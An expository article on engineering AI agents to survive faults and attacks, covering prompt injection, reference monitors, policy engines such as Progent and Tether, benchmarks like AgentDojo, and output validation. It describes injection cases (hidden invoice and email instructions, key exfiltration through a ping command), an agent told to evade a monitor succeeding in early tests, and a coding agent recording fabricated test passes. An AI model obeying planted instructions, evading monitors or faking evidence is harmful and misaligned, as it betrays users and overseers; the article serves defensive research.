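# Survivability engineering for AI systems: enforcing limits, checking outputs, containing faults and recovering

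## What does survivability mean for an AI system?

Survivability engineering means designing a system so that its essential functions continue and damage stays limited when a part fails or an attacker gets in. The idea took shape in the late 1990s at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, in work on large computer networks with no central control. *A Case Study in Survivable Network System Analysis* (Ellison, Linger and colleagues, 1998) defined survivability as a system's capability to fulfil its mission in time despite attacks, failures or accidents. *Survivability (glossary)* (2025), an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, still gives this definition and adds that attacks come from outside, failures from inside and accidents from the environment.

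Applied to AI, survivability engineering treats a language model as one component of a larger system. The model will sometimes be wrong, and outsiders will sometimes manipulate it, so the designer uses the ordinary software around it to enforce the guarantees. "Survivability engineering" is not an established term in AI research. The people who work on its parts call them agent security, guardrails, runtime governance, dependable computing or safety engineering, and they do not always read one another's work.

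### The mission and its essential services

A survivable system fulfills its mission even if particular machines or programs fail. *Survivable Network Analysis Method* (Mead, Ellison and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a financial system that goes down for 12 hours. If a hurricane has cut power across the region, and the system keeps its data intact and confidential and resumes its essential services afterwards, it has fulfilled its mission. If it goes down for as long on an ordinary day, it has failed, even with all its data intact. Judging whether a system is survivable therefore requires first specifying what it is for and what conditions it should withstand.

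The designer therefore begins by choosing the essential services, the functions that must continue when the environment turns hostile. The list can be very short. Ellison and colleagues analyzed Sentinel, a program for managing mental health treatment plans. It had six normal uses, among them entering a plan, changing a patient's medication and reporting to administrators. Together with the developer's staff, they judged only viewing an existing plan to be essential, because a clinician may need it at once in an emergency. The other five uses could wait for hours or even days. They also named one essential asset, the plans themselves, which had to stay correct and confidential. From this, they identified the components to protect first, the reporting engine and the database. The SEI built a method of analysis on this step of choosing what is essential. For an office assistant that runs on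 a language model, the same exercise might put reading the calendar above sending email, or the reverse, depending on the office.

This is a different aim from preventing every breach. Mead and colleagues start from the premise that no amount of security can guarantee that intruders stay out, and a designer who plans only to keep them out has no plan for the day one gets in. The SEI asked for three capabilities:

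- **Resistance** is the capability to repel attacks.
- **Recognition** is the capability to detect attacks as they occur and to work out how far the damage extends.
- **Recovery** is the capability to maintain essential services during an attack, limit the damage and restore full service afterwards.

Recovery has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech, because it includes the time when things are still going wrong. Mead and colleagues add a fourth property, adaptation, which they suspect is the hardest of the four. It means changing the system based on past intrusions.

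They also point out that during an incident it is often impossible to tell an attack from an accident, and the system has to respond before anyone knows which it was. This applies well to AI. An agent may send money to the wrong account because the model misread a number or because somebody tricked it, and the tool call and the loss can be identical in both cases.

Wing (2000), in *Towards a Science of Survivability*, described two research traditions that the field had to join. Designers of fault-tolerant systems assumed unreliable components and well-behaved users, while designers of secure systems assumed reliable components and malicious users. A survivable system must handle both unreliable components and malicious users, and Wing warned that techniques do not simply transfer from one setting to the other. Redundancy, for instance, works when components fail independently, but an attacker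 can look for failures that trigger others. The warning seems to apply to language models too, because text that misleads one model may well mislead a second copy added to check it.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three words that people often use interchangeably. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error.

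For example, an agent that pays a company's bills receives a poor scan of an invoice for €1,250.00, and its model reads the amount as €12,500. The fault is the weakness that makes the model misread such scans. It was dormant while the agent processed hundreds of clean invoices, and this scan activated it. The error is the wrong amount in the agent's working text, and it has not yet affected anyone outside the system. The failure occurs when the agent pays €12,500.

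The distinction matters because many errors never become failures. No one can promise a language model that never misreads, but a designer can still keep a misreading from causing a wrong payment. For example, a small program can compare the amount with the purchase order and stop the payment if they differ. Whether a wrong figure counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. It is a failure of the model considered alone, but only an error within the payment system. Much of survivability engineering consists of building enough safeguards around the model that its failures remain errors in the larger system.

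The same vocabulary covers deliberate attacks. Avizienis and colleagues define a *vulnerability* as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. Suppose a fraudster hides a line in the invoice telling whoever processes it to pay a different account. The hidden line is the external fault, and the model's tendency to act on it is the vulnerability. Their taxonomy also includes partial failure, which may leave the system in a *degraded mode* that still offers some of the services its users need. For example, a bill-paying agent might lose access to the bank but still be able to sort and file invoices.

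### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text. Whatever happens in the world happens through the *harness*, the ordinary software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and keeps state. One round goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of the task so far.
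2. The model produces text. If the task needs something from outside, that text contains a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments (say, a payment tool with a recipient and an amount).
3. The harness reads the call and runs the program behind it.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the next round begins. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another call.

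After step 2 of the loop, the payment is still only a text proposal that the harness can refuse to act on. Whatever enters the context in step 4 stays there for later rounds, so one wrong figure or planted sentence can influence many later calls.

### Prompt injection

The context is a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The developer's rules go into it, and so does the text of any web page or email that a tool has fetched. As Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, point out, language models have no formal way to distinguish the instructions in that sequence from the data. *Prompt injection* exploits the gap: an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent will read, in order to redirect it. (Some writers also use the term for a user who types instructions to override the developer's. Here it means the hidden kind.)

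Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's unread email, and one message contains a request to forward the latest security code to an outside address. Once the harness fetches the message and adds it to the context, the model's input contains two requests, one from the user and one from a stranger. The model may produce a tool call for the stranger's request. That call goes out with the user's permissions, even though the attacker never had access to the model or the user's computer.

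*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares this problem with two older ones in computing. Databases use "prepared statements" to keep a user's input from running as a command, and operating systems mark a region of memory as writable or executable but never both, so that data from outside cannot run as code. Both remedies depend on a point in the machine where code can be separated from data, and a language model has no such point. Developers put markers around untrusted text and train models to ignore instructions inside them, but according to the paper, persistent attackers have kept finding ways around these defenses.

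Completely separating instructions from data would also prevent some behavior that users want. An agent that learns to use an unfamiliar service from its documentation is following instructions it found in data. Separation would not be enough either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that hostile data can corrupt a task through the arguments of a tool call even when the model obeys no outside instruction. For example, an agent that copies a forged account number from an otherwise ordinary invoice sends the money to the forger, even though the number contains no command.

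### The reference monitor and the untrusted model

If nobody can guarantee what the model will propose, any guarantee has to cover what the harness will carry out. Computer security has long used a *reference monitor* for this, a component that checks every protected action against a policy before the action runs, and that nothing in the system can bypass. The concept goes back to work for the US Air Force's Electronic Systems Division in the early 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) came out of that work. Security researchers call the requirement to check every protected action complete mediation, and a single unchecked route to the network or the file system defeats it.

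A *policy* is an explicit rule that states which actions or data flows the system allows. The bill-paying agent's policy might be to pay only accounts in the supplier register, and never more than €5,000 without a manager's approval. The monitor then refuses the payment to the fraudster's account, which is not in the register, and the misread €12,500. It would still allow a payment of €1,520 if the agent misread €1,250, because the policy permits that payment and a reference monitor enforces only the policy. Catching this smaller mistake takes a different measure, such as the comparison with the purchase order.

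The *trusted computing base* consists of the parts that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate programs from one another, the policy and the reference monitor. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, because it means that the guarantee depends on these parts, not that they are trustworthy. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* adds that a system must be trusted *for* a purpose, which in this field is meeting the needs stated in the policy. Designers try to keep the base small, with most tools outside it, because a bug in any part of it can void the guarantee.

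The position paper would also place the model outside it. It compares the model to a program running on an operating system, which treats every program as potentially hostile and has to withstand whatever requests it makes. Treating the model as untrusted in this sense means that the security argument makes no assumption about the model's behaviour. The argument should therefore hold whether a forbidden action comes from a planted instruction, a mistake or an objective the model has that its developers did not intend. It should also still hold if the model is replaced by another. On this view, if the model proposes a forbidden action and the monitor blocks it, no security violation has occurred.

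Writing the policy then becomes the hard part. Conventional programs do a fixed job, so their developers can list the permissions they need in advance. An agent gets its job in ordinary language and may get a new one halfway through. Someone or something has to turn "sort out my travel, but don't share anything sensitive" into rules that a program can apply, and the paper acknowledges that checking whether such rules capture what the user meant is still an open research problem. A second language model could judge each action instead, but the trusted base would then include a component with the same weaknesses that made the designer distrust the first model. The paper supports its position by analysing eleven real attacks after the fact and arguing that established principles, properly implemented, could have prevented them. The argument is well reasoned, but it isn't experimental evidence,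 and tests against attackers who adapt are needed to show whether system-level defence works better than hardening the model.

### The measures and their older counterparts

Six measures recur in the work on AI systems. All six fit within the SEI's three capabilities, and most of them closely resemble strategies that Mead and colleagues described in 2000.

| Measure | What it does for an agent | Main capability | Relative from 2000 |
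|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime enforcement | Refuses a tool call that breaks the policy, before the call runs | Resistance | Access controls |
| Deterministic validation | Checks a model's output with a fixed program that always gives the same verdict on the same input | Recognition | Integrity checking |
| Provenance tracking | Records where data, instructions or actions came from | Recognition | System auditing and application logs |
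| Fault containment | Limits how far the effects of one failure can reach | Recovery | Functional isolation |
| Recovery in the narrow sense | Restores an earlier state, or offsets an action that the agent cannot simply reverse | Recovery | Backup and restoration |
| Degraded operation | Keeps the essential services running with fewer functions | Recovery | Reconfiguration, or a return to manual work |

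Some of these placements are debatable. Provenance records help an investigator see what went wrong, but they serve resistance when a monitor uses them to stop secret data from leaving. A validator that blocks a bad output also serves resistance. Containment is harder to place because Mead and colleagues list functional isolation under resistance, since it stops an attack on one service from compromising the next, but put strategies for limiting damage under recovery. The table places containment under recovery because it is useful after something has already failed.

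### How researchers measure resistance

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, is the test that comes up most often in this literature. It is a set of simulated applications in which an agent does office work while an attacker tampers with the data. Its four environments are a workspace (email, calendar and files), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 *user tasks*, such as booking the cheapest top-rated hotel in London for a given date, and 27 *injection tasks*, which are the attacker's goals, such as getting the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. Pairing each user task with each injection task from the same environment gives 629 security cases: 240 for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for banking.

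In each case the attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email that the agent has to open. The agent then runs, making up to 18 tool calls on the longest tasks. When it finishes, fixed programs inspect the state of the simulated applications to check whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. The designers avoided the common shortcut of having a language model grade the result, because an injection that works on the agent might work on the grader too.

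Debenedetti and colleagues report three numbers. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when it is not under attack. *Utility under attack* is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The attack success rate means little without the other two. An agent that refuses every request has a perfect rate of zero but is useless. Incompetence also lowers the rate. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after they began following the injected instructions. The scores from that year (under 66% of tasks solved without an attack, and attacks that succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents) are for models that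 have long since been replaced, but a low attack success rate can still be mistaken for security.

Of the three numbers, utility under attack is closest to the SEI's definition, since it measures whether the agent fulfilled its mission despite the attack. But AgentDojo mainly tests resistance. It does not measure whether the system noticed a successful attack or could repair the damage afterwards, and its hostile events are all injections, with no crashed servers or lost connections.

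A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks but fail against an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows the defence and changes the attack until it works. Debenedetti and colleagues partly address this by sometimes running several attacks on each case and counting the attack as successful if any of them gets through. They also made AgentDojo extensible so that others could add attacks aimed at a particular defence. Evaluators still have to choose to add them, and many of the 2026 results are from preprints whose authors tested their own designs.

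Researchers have kept using AgentDojo. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes it as a standard framework for research on prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) says it has more than 900 combinations of user task and attack, so percentages from different years may not refer to the same cases. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a guard model in front of each tool call, reports both attack success and task completion on AgentDojo. It also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer workflows and includes some helpful third-party instructions. On AgentDyn, a defence that ignores every instruction found in data could keep attack success low but fail to complete the user's tasks.

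## How can a rule be enforced when an agent acts?

The time to enforce a rule on an agent is after the model has proposed a tool call and before the harness runs it. A monitor at that point handles every call in the same order:

1. **Intercept.** The harness passes the proposed call to the monitor instead of running it.
2. **Normalise.** The monitor puts the arguments into one standard form, so that two spellings of the same address or file path get the same verdict.
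3. **Look up.** It finds the rules for this tool and, if any of them depend on earlier actions, the record of what the agent has done so far.
4. **Decide.** It allows the call, denies it, rewrites it into a safer one, or holds it until a person answers.

If the monitor denies a call, the harness usually returns an error message to the model, which can then try another way of doing the task. If the monitor allows the call, the harness has to run exactly the version that the monitor examined. Otherwise an attacker can look for a string that the monitor parses as one address and the mail server parses as another.

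### An example: emailing only the people the user named

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to process a request for a quote and email an acknowledgement to one named person. The document the agent opens contains a planted instruction to also send the quote to an "external auditor".

To enforce the rule, the harness has to build a list of permitted recipients, R, from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. Suppose R contains only alice@corp.com. For each call to the email tool, the monitor collects every address in the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields into a set T and allows the call only if T ⊆ R, meaning that every address in T is also in R. The message to the auditor fails this test however persuasive the planted text was, because the monitor runs the test without consulting the model.

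A tool allow-list can't enforce this rule because it only lists the tools the agent may use. The task requires the email tool, so the list must allow it, and the message to the auditor gets through. Removing the tool would stop the attack, but also the acknowledgement. Du and colleagues measured this trade-off on AgentDyn, the benchmark with longer workflows. A defence that only restricted the available tools cut attack success from 53.7% to zero, but the agent completed none of its users' tasks. Limiting the arguments of individual calls, based on the user's request, cut attack success to 22.4%. With these limits, the agent still completed 65.0% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 68.3% with no defence.

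The recipient rule also has a gap, because an agent that can share documents, send calendar invitations or open web addresses can leak the quote without sending any email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case involving the coding agent Claude Code. The agent asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping`, a command that tests a network connection, without approval. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the name of the server to ping. Looking up that name would then send the keys to the attacker. The developers had treated `ping` as harmless without restricting its arguments.

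### AgentSpec and Progent

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new employee might also be called Bob. The rule triggers before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the action, call a predefined action, or have a language model re-examine the plan. A designer can't base a guarantee on this last option, because it again relies on a model's judgment.

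They tested the language in three settings. For agents that write and run code, the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions on a benchmark covering 25 types of vulnerability. For agents that control robots, the rules eliminated all hazardous actions across ten categories, including fire and electric shock. For self-driving vehicles, the rules prevented every offence in situations that lead to traffic offences. The checks took milliseconds. These are good results for known hazards, for which the researchers had supplied rules.

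Rules written by a model did less well. The rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for robots caught only 70.96% of the hazards, although 95.56% of what they flagged was hazardous. In the driving tests, o1's rules prevented the offence in five of eight scenarios.

AgentSpec allows an action unless a rule intervenes, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every tool call that no rule permits. A Progent policy lists the permitted combinations of tool and arguments. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires.

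An agent often finds out what its task requires only along the way, so Progent has a language model write the first policy and propose updates. In the running example of Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week" says:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes to allow three more tools: one to read email, one to look up the user's Slack name and one to post.
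3. The agent learns that the Slack name is "alice", and the model proposes to allow posts to that name only.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If the model falls for it, it proposes to allow the email-sending tool.

Before any update takes effect, Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't, Progent applies it automatically, as at step 3. The updates at steps 2 and 4 add permissions, so they need approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*: the set of allowed calls cannot grow without explicit approval. For this guarantee to hold, an update that drops one permission and adds another must also go to the approver.

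The guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that writes the updates. But it covers only changes to the policy, so the first policy can still be too loose. The guarantee also depends on the approver, who has to tell the useful request at step 2 from the malicious one at step 4, because both came from an email and the solver classifies them identically. The operator can send such requests to a person, deny them all or approve them all. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not stop an attack that makes the agent give its user a false answer.

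In the tests that Shi and colleagues ran on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the agent stayed about as useful on both. Du and colleagues, who were promoting a rival design, later ran Progent on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, Progent |
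|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 7.1% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 2.2% | 68.3% | 6.7% |
| DTap | 38.7% | 31.1% | 80.7% | 77.1% |

The AgentDojo and ASB rows broadly agree with the original claims. On AgentDyn, Progent stopped nearly all attacks but also nearly all useful work. On DTap, where an automated attacker generates the attacks instead of filling in fixed templates, Progent made little difference. The comparison cites Progent's 2025 version, and the results may depend on how the rival team configured Progent. Still, developers whose agents must change plans midway shouldn't expect the AgentDojo figures to apply to them.

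### Rules that depend on earlier actions

The same call can be safe at one moment and harmful a minute later. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that uploads a status report to an outside site, which is allowed. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the identical upload command again. A monitor that checks only the command has to allow both uploads or deny both.

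Tether, their policy engine, solves this by keeping state. It gives every file a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and updates the labels as the agent works. When the agent copies a file, the copy's label becomes at least as restrictive as the original's. The agent can upload a file to an outside site only if the file is labeled Public. After the copy, the report is Sensitive, so the monitor refuses the second upload. The same rule works if the agent passes the inventory through ten temporary files first.

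It is harder to tell what a shell command does, because a one-line command can start a script that does anything. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds its outgoing network traffic at a proxy. From these records it infers a list of simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits them, Tether applies the file changes to the real file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

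Tether's inference is conservative. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, which causes some false alarms. For example, a text search across the whole disk opens every secret file on it, so Tether treats the agent as having read them all.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved seven properties of it. One is that once the agent has seen sensitive or untrusted data, the monitor denies every attempt to gain administrator rights, however long the run. The proofs cover only the simple actions. They only tested the step that translates real system requests into simple actions, which is part of the trusted computing base. When they told an AI agent to get around the monitor, it succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, which had missed hard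 links (second names for the same file), among other things. After repairs, the agent's success rate fell to zero.

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two coding benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks and wrongly interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model and run with its default rules, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs.

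The in-scope count leaves out runs that used databases or background processes, which Tether can block entirely but can't yet track in detail. Sistla and colleagues judge that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require understanding content, which no formal monitor can do. For example, an agent that writes a deliberate flaw into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about data flow. The team also refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks, so false alarms could well be more common on unfamiliar work.

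A rule can also depend on a running total of the agent's past actions. Du and colleagues describe a planted log entry that gets an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service down. Their monitor blocks any call that would exceed a total stated in the user's request, such as three emails. If activity is only unusual compared with past runs, the monitor holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. This softer response is a useful alarm, but it leaves the decision to the model.

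### What a monitor can enforce in principle

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) summarises a basic limit from Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). A monitor that watches a program, has no information about what the program will do next and can only halt it can enforce exactly the *safety properties*, which state that some bad event never happens.

A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The agent never emails a stranger" is broken by the first email to a stranger, and a monitor can halt the agent just before it sends that email. "The agent eventually answers the customer" is a *liveness property*, which says that something good happens at some point. No finite record of the agent's work can show that it has broken this rule, because the answer may still come. Halting the agent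 before it answers would prevent it from ever doing so.

A deadline changes this, because a rule such as "The agent answers within a day" fails at a definite moment and so counts as a safety property. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) builds monitors for such bounded-response rules, alongside ordinary prohibitions, into the core of the operating system. Each rule becomes a small state machine, and all read the same updated record of events. But a monitor that can only halt still can't produce the answer when the day runs out, so the designer has to give it another action, such as passing the complaint to a person.

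Later theorists studied monitors with more powers. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) recounts how "edit automata", which can drop a program's actions and insert new ones, also enforce some liveness properties. A monitor still cannot prevent some events it can observe, such as the arrival of an email. Sistla and colleagues note that Tether cannot precisely guarantee that a secret has no influence on what an outsider sees, because that would require comparing many possible runs, and a monitor observes only one.

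### Shields for learning agents

Halting just before the violation can also be too late. If a car is speeding toward a wall, every remaining action may end in a crash, so the monitor needed to act several seconds earlier. Researchers encountered this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. Their solution is a *shield*, an enforcer that looks ahead.

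*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains how designers compute a shield. They start from a safety rule and a model of how the environment can behave, and treat the two as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. Solving the game identifies every action in each situation that leaves the agent able to stay safe forever. A *pre-shield* offers the agent only those actions, while a *post-shield* lets the agent choose and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

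In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), shielded agents did at least as well at their tasks as unshielded ones, and mostly learned better. The main drawback is that shielding needs a model of the environment, which requires someone to know, at least roughly, which actions are unsafe in which situations. This is feasible for a video game, and Könighofer and colleagues cite a project that specified 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games. It is much harder for an office agent, whose environment includes other people's inboxes and the open web. AgentSpec, Progent and Tether therefore use the proposed action and past events, without computing everything that could follow.

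### When enforcement binds

A correct rule doesn't help if the agent can get around the monitor. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, list four conditions that a control has to meet before it binds the agent:

- **The monitor runs in a separate process**, where the agent can't change its code, settings or stored data.
- **The monitor sits on the only path to the action.** If the agent's own software decides when to call the monitor, a compromised agent can skip the call.
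- **The monitor fails closed.** If it is unreachable or returns an invalid reply, the harness refuses the action. The agent also can't start without it.
- **Outsiders can check its record.** It logs every allowed action in a form that they can verify with a key whose secret half the monitor does not hold.

The case for enforcing rules in a separate process is strongest for agents that run code. Many guardrails are functions inside the same Python program as the agent, and code running in that program can replace a guardrail with a function that allows every action. An agent that can only request a few fixed tools cannot do this unless one of the tools allows it. AgentSpec works through hooks in the agent's own framework, so it seems to have the same weakness whenever the agent's code runs in the same process.

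If a monitor fails closed, an attacker who can overload it can't get a forbidden action through but can stop the agent's work. Dobrin and Chmiel accept this and leave the operator to handle the outage. For a system meant to keep a service running, that outage may be the harm the attacker wanted.

Their kernel, a separate program written in Rust, is meant to meet all four conditions, and they describe its fail-closed behaviour as machine-checked. They used Z3, an SMT solver, to prove that in a simplified model of the system, a working gate configured to fail closed never allows an action during a communication error. They then used Kani, a tool that checks Rust code exhaustively, on the function that decides whether a request may proceed when the kernel has been failing. The function takes one of three states and two yes-or-no values, giving twelve possible cases, and Kani confirmed that it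 permits a request only in the intended ones.

The second proof covers code that actually runs, which most projects can't offer, but it covers only a very small part of that code. Dobrin and Chmiel say they tested, but did not prove, the parts that evaluate policy, sign approvals and maintain the log. They also assume that the host machine and the network gates are sound, and that the agent can't read the operator's signing key or tamper with the settings of a helper program that stores policy. If an operator signs a bad policy, the system will still enforce it.

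They also ran an adversarial program against a copy of their company's self-modifying system. It attempted 1,000 changes. The kernel blocked all 704 that targeted the safety-critical core and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the kill switch on, it blocked all 300 further attempts. The result is encouraging for the kinds of attack the team thought of, but the same team built the kernel, the adversary and the test, no outside group had yet tried to break the live system, and the run did not confirm that permitted changes persisted.

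### Who writes the policy?

All of these systems enforce the policy they are given, so the policy has to be right, and writing one by hand is slow. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for the Linux operating system, took the security community about five years. Their own benchmark policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, and they needed a language model and repeated trials to write it. An administrator can put this much work into standing rules that apply to every task, but nobody can do so for each new request a user types.

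A model usually drafts the rules for each task, so an otherwise deterministic chain starts with an unreliable component. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a complete check of the draft would have to establish that the request in ordinary language, N, and the formal policy, P, agree on whether to authorise each action in every state the system can reach. But N has no exact meaning to compare with P. If a user writes "send the figures to the team, but nothing sensitive", somebody has to decide who is on the team and which figures are sensitive. Any automatic procedure that decides this has to interpret language, so it can also be wrong.

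A program can still check a good deal about P alone. Progent's solver can check whether a new policy is looser than the old one. Lean can confirm that Tether's policy never lets data labelled secret reach a host outside the local network. The proof can be trusted even though a language model helped write it, because Lean checks every step. But people chose that property and labelled the secret files, and a file they failed to label can leak even though the proof holds.

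*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to narrow the gap, all open research problems. Designers could fix the vocabulary in advance, with agreed lists of trusted sites and sensitive data. They could restrict the form of requests and policies until an imperfect check becomes reliable enough to use. They could also look for translation methods with a known bound on how far the policy can differ from the request.

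The email rule has the same gap. "Only the recipients the user named" is precise, and a monitor can enforce it perfectly. But the user in Progent's example named no recipients and asked the agent to do what Alice's email said. If Alice's list had included "send Tom the minutes", a strict monitor would have blocked a message the user wanted. A looser rule that accepts any recipient named in Alice's email would allow that message, but it would also allow messages to any address an attacker had inserted into the email. The remaining option is to ask the user, which works only as well as busy people judge such requests.

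## Which model outputs can a fixed program check?

Permission rules alone would let the bill-paying agent send €1,520 for an invoice of €1,250. Deterministic validation is meant to catch that mistake by using a fixed program to check whether the content of the request is right.

The checker has to be deterministic, but the model's output can vary. If the agent reads the same scan five times, it may propose €1,250 four times and €1,520 once, and the checker will accept the first figure and reject the second every time. A developer can therefore test the checker like ordinary software and keep it when switching to a new model. The checker's input includes any records it consults, so its result for a payment can change if somebody edits the purchase order. If one of its rules is wrong, the checker will repeat the same error each time.

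### One payment at six levels

Suppose the agent produces a payment request in which everything is right except the amount, €1,520. A designer could check it in six ways:

| Level | What the program checks | Result for the €1,520 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Format and schema | The request is valid JSON, a common text format for structured data, and has all the required fields | Passes |
| Types and ranges | The amount is a positive number up to €5,000, and the due date is a real date | Passes |
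| Consistency with a database | The account number belongs to this supplier, and nobody has paid this invoice yet | Passes |
| Business or physical rules | The amount equals the total on the purchase order | Fails, because the order was for €1,250 |
| Tests | The bank's test system accepts the request in a trial run | Passes |
| Formal proof | The payment software can never pay the same invoice twice | Passes |

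Only the comparison with the purchase order catches the error. An electricity bill has no purchase order, so the same misreading on one would pass all six levels. The designer could instead compare the bill with last year's average, which would catch a reading of €12,500 but probably not one of €1,520.

Tests and proofs are more useful when the model's output is code, which will run many times on inputs nobody has seen yet. A test covers the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every input in the mathematical model of the program. Either way, the evidence has to come from outside the agent. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents had to show test results before a feature counted as delivered. One agent recorded "passed" for features it had never tested, and the paper lists 78 incidents of fabricated evidence. Gorinevski then changed the system so that a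 single operation runs the tests, computes a fingerprint of the test files and records the result. The agent can start that operation but can't write the result itself.

### Constrained decoding guarantees the form

Developers can enforce the format during generation instead of checking it afterwards. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token and then choosing one. *Constrained decoding* rules out every token that would break the required format before the model chooses. Software first converts the schema into a table that lists which tokens may come next at each point in the output. For example, the table allows a digit after `"amount":` but not a letter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the software builds this table once per schema, so each step needs only a quick lookup.

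In the notation of *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), let pₜ(v) be the model's probability for token v at step t, and Vₜ the set of tokens allowed there. The decoder then samples from

qₜ(v) = pₜ(v) / Σ pₜ(u), summing over all u in Vₜ,

for tokens in Vₜ, and gives every other token a probability of zero. *ChopChop* (2025) calls a constrained decoder *sound* if every output it produces satisfies the constraint, and *complete* if it can produce every output that does. Neither property has anything to do with truth. Both 1250 and 1520 are legal numbers, and if the model favours the wrong one, the decoder will usually write it.

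*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema, and with constraints all of them did. Constraints also removed some content errors, such as prices written as text instead of numbers. But one task needed two tool calls, a web search and an email, and the smallest model made only the search. The schema required at least one call, so the output was valid. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

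Forcing a model's output to fit a schema can make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave a calendar task to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Every output fitted the schema whether or not the decoder enforced it, but the share of correct bookings fell from 91.5% when the prompt merely asked for JSON to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Ray recommends letting a small model work out its answer first and formatting it afterwards, though another small model in his tests did better with constraints. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that constraints didn't change the accuracy of tool calls for models that already got the format right. For one that didn't, they raised valid formatting by 15.5 percentage points but accuracy by only 5.5.

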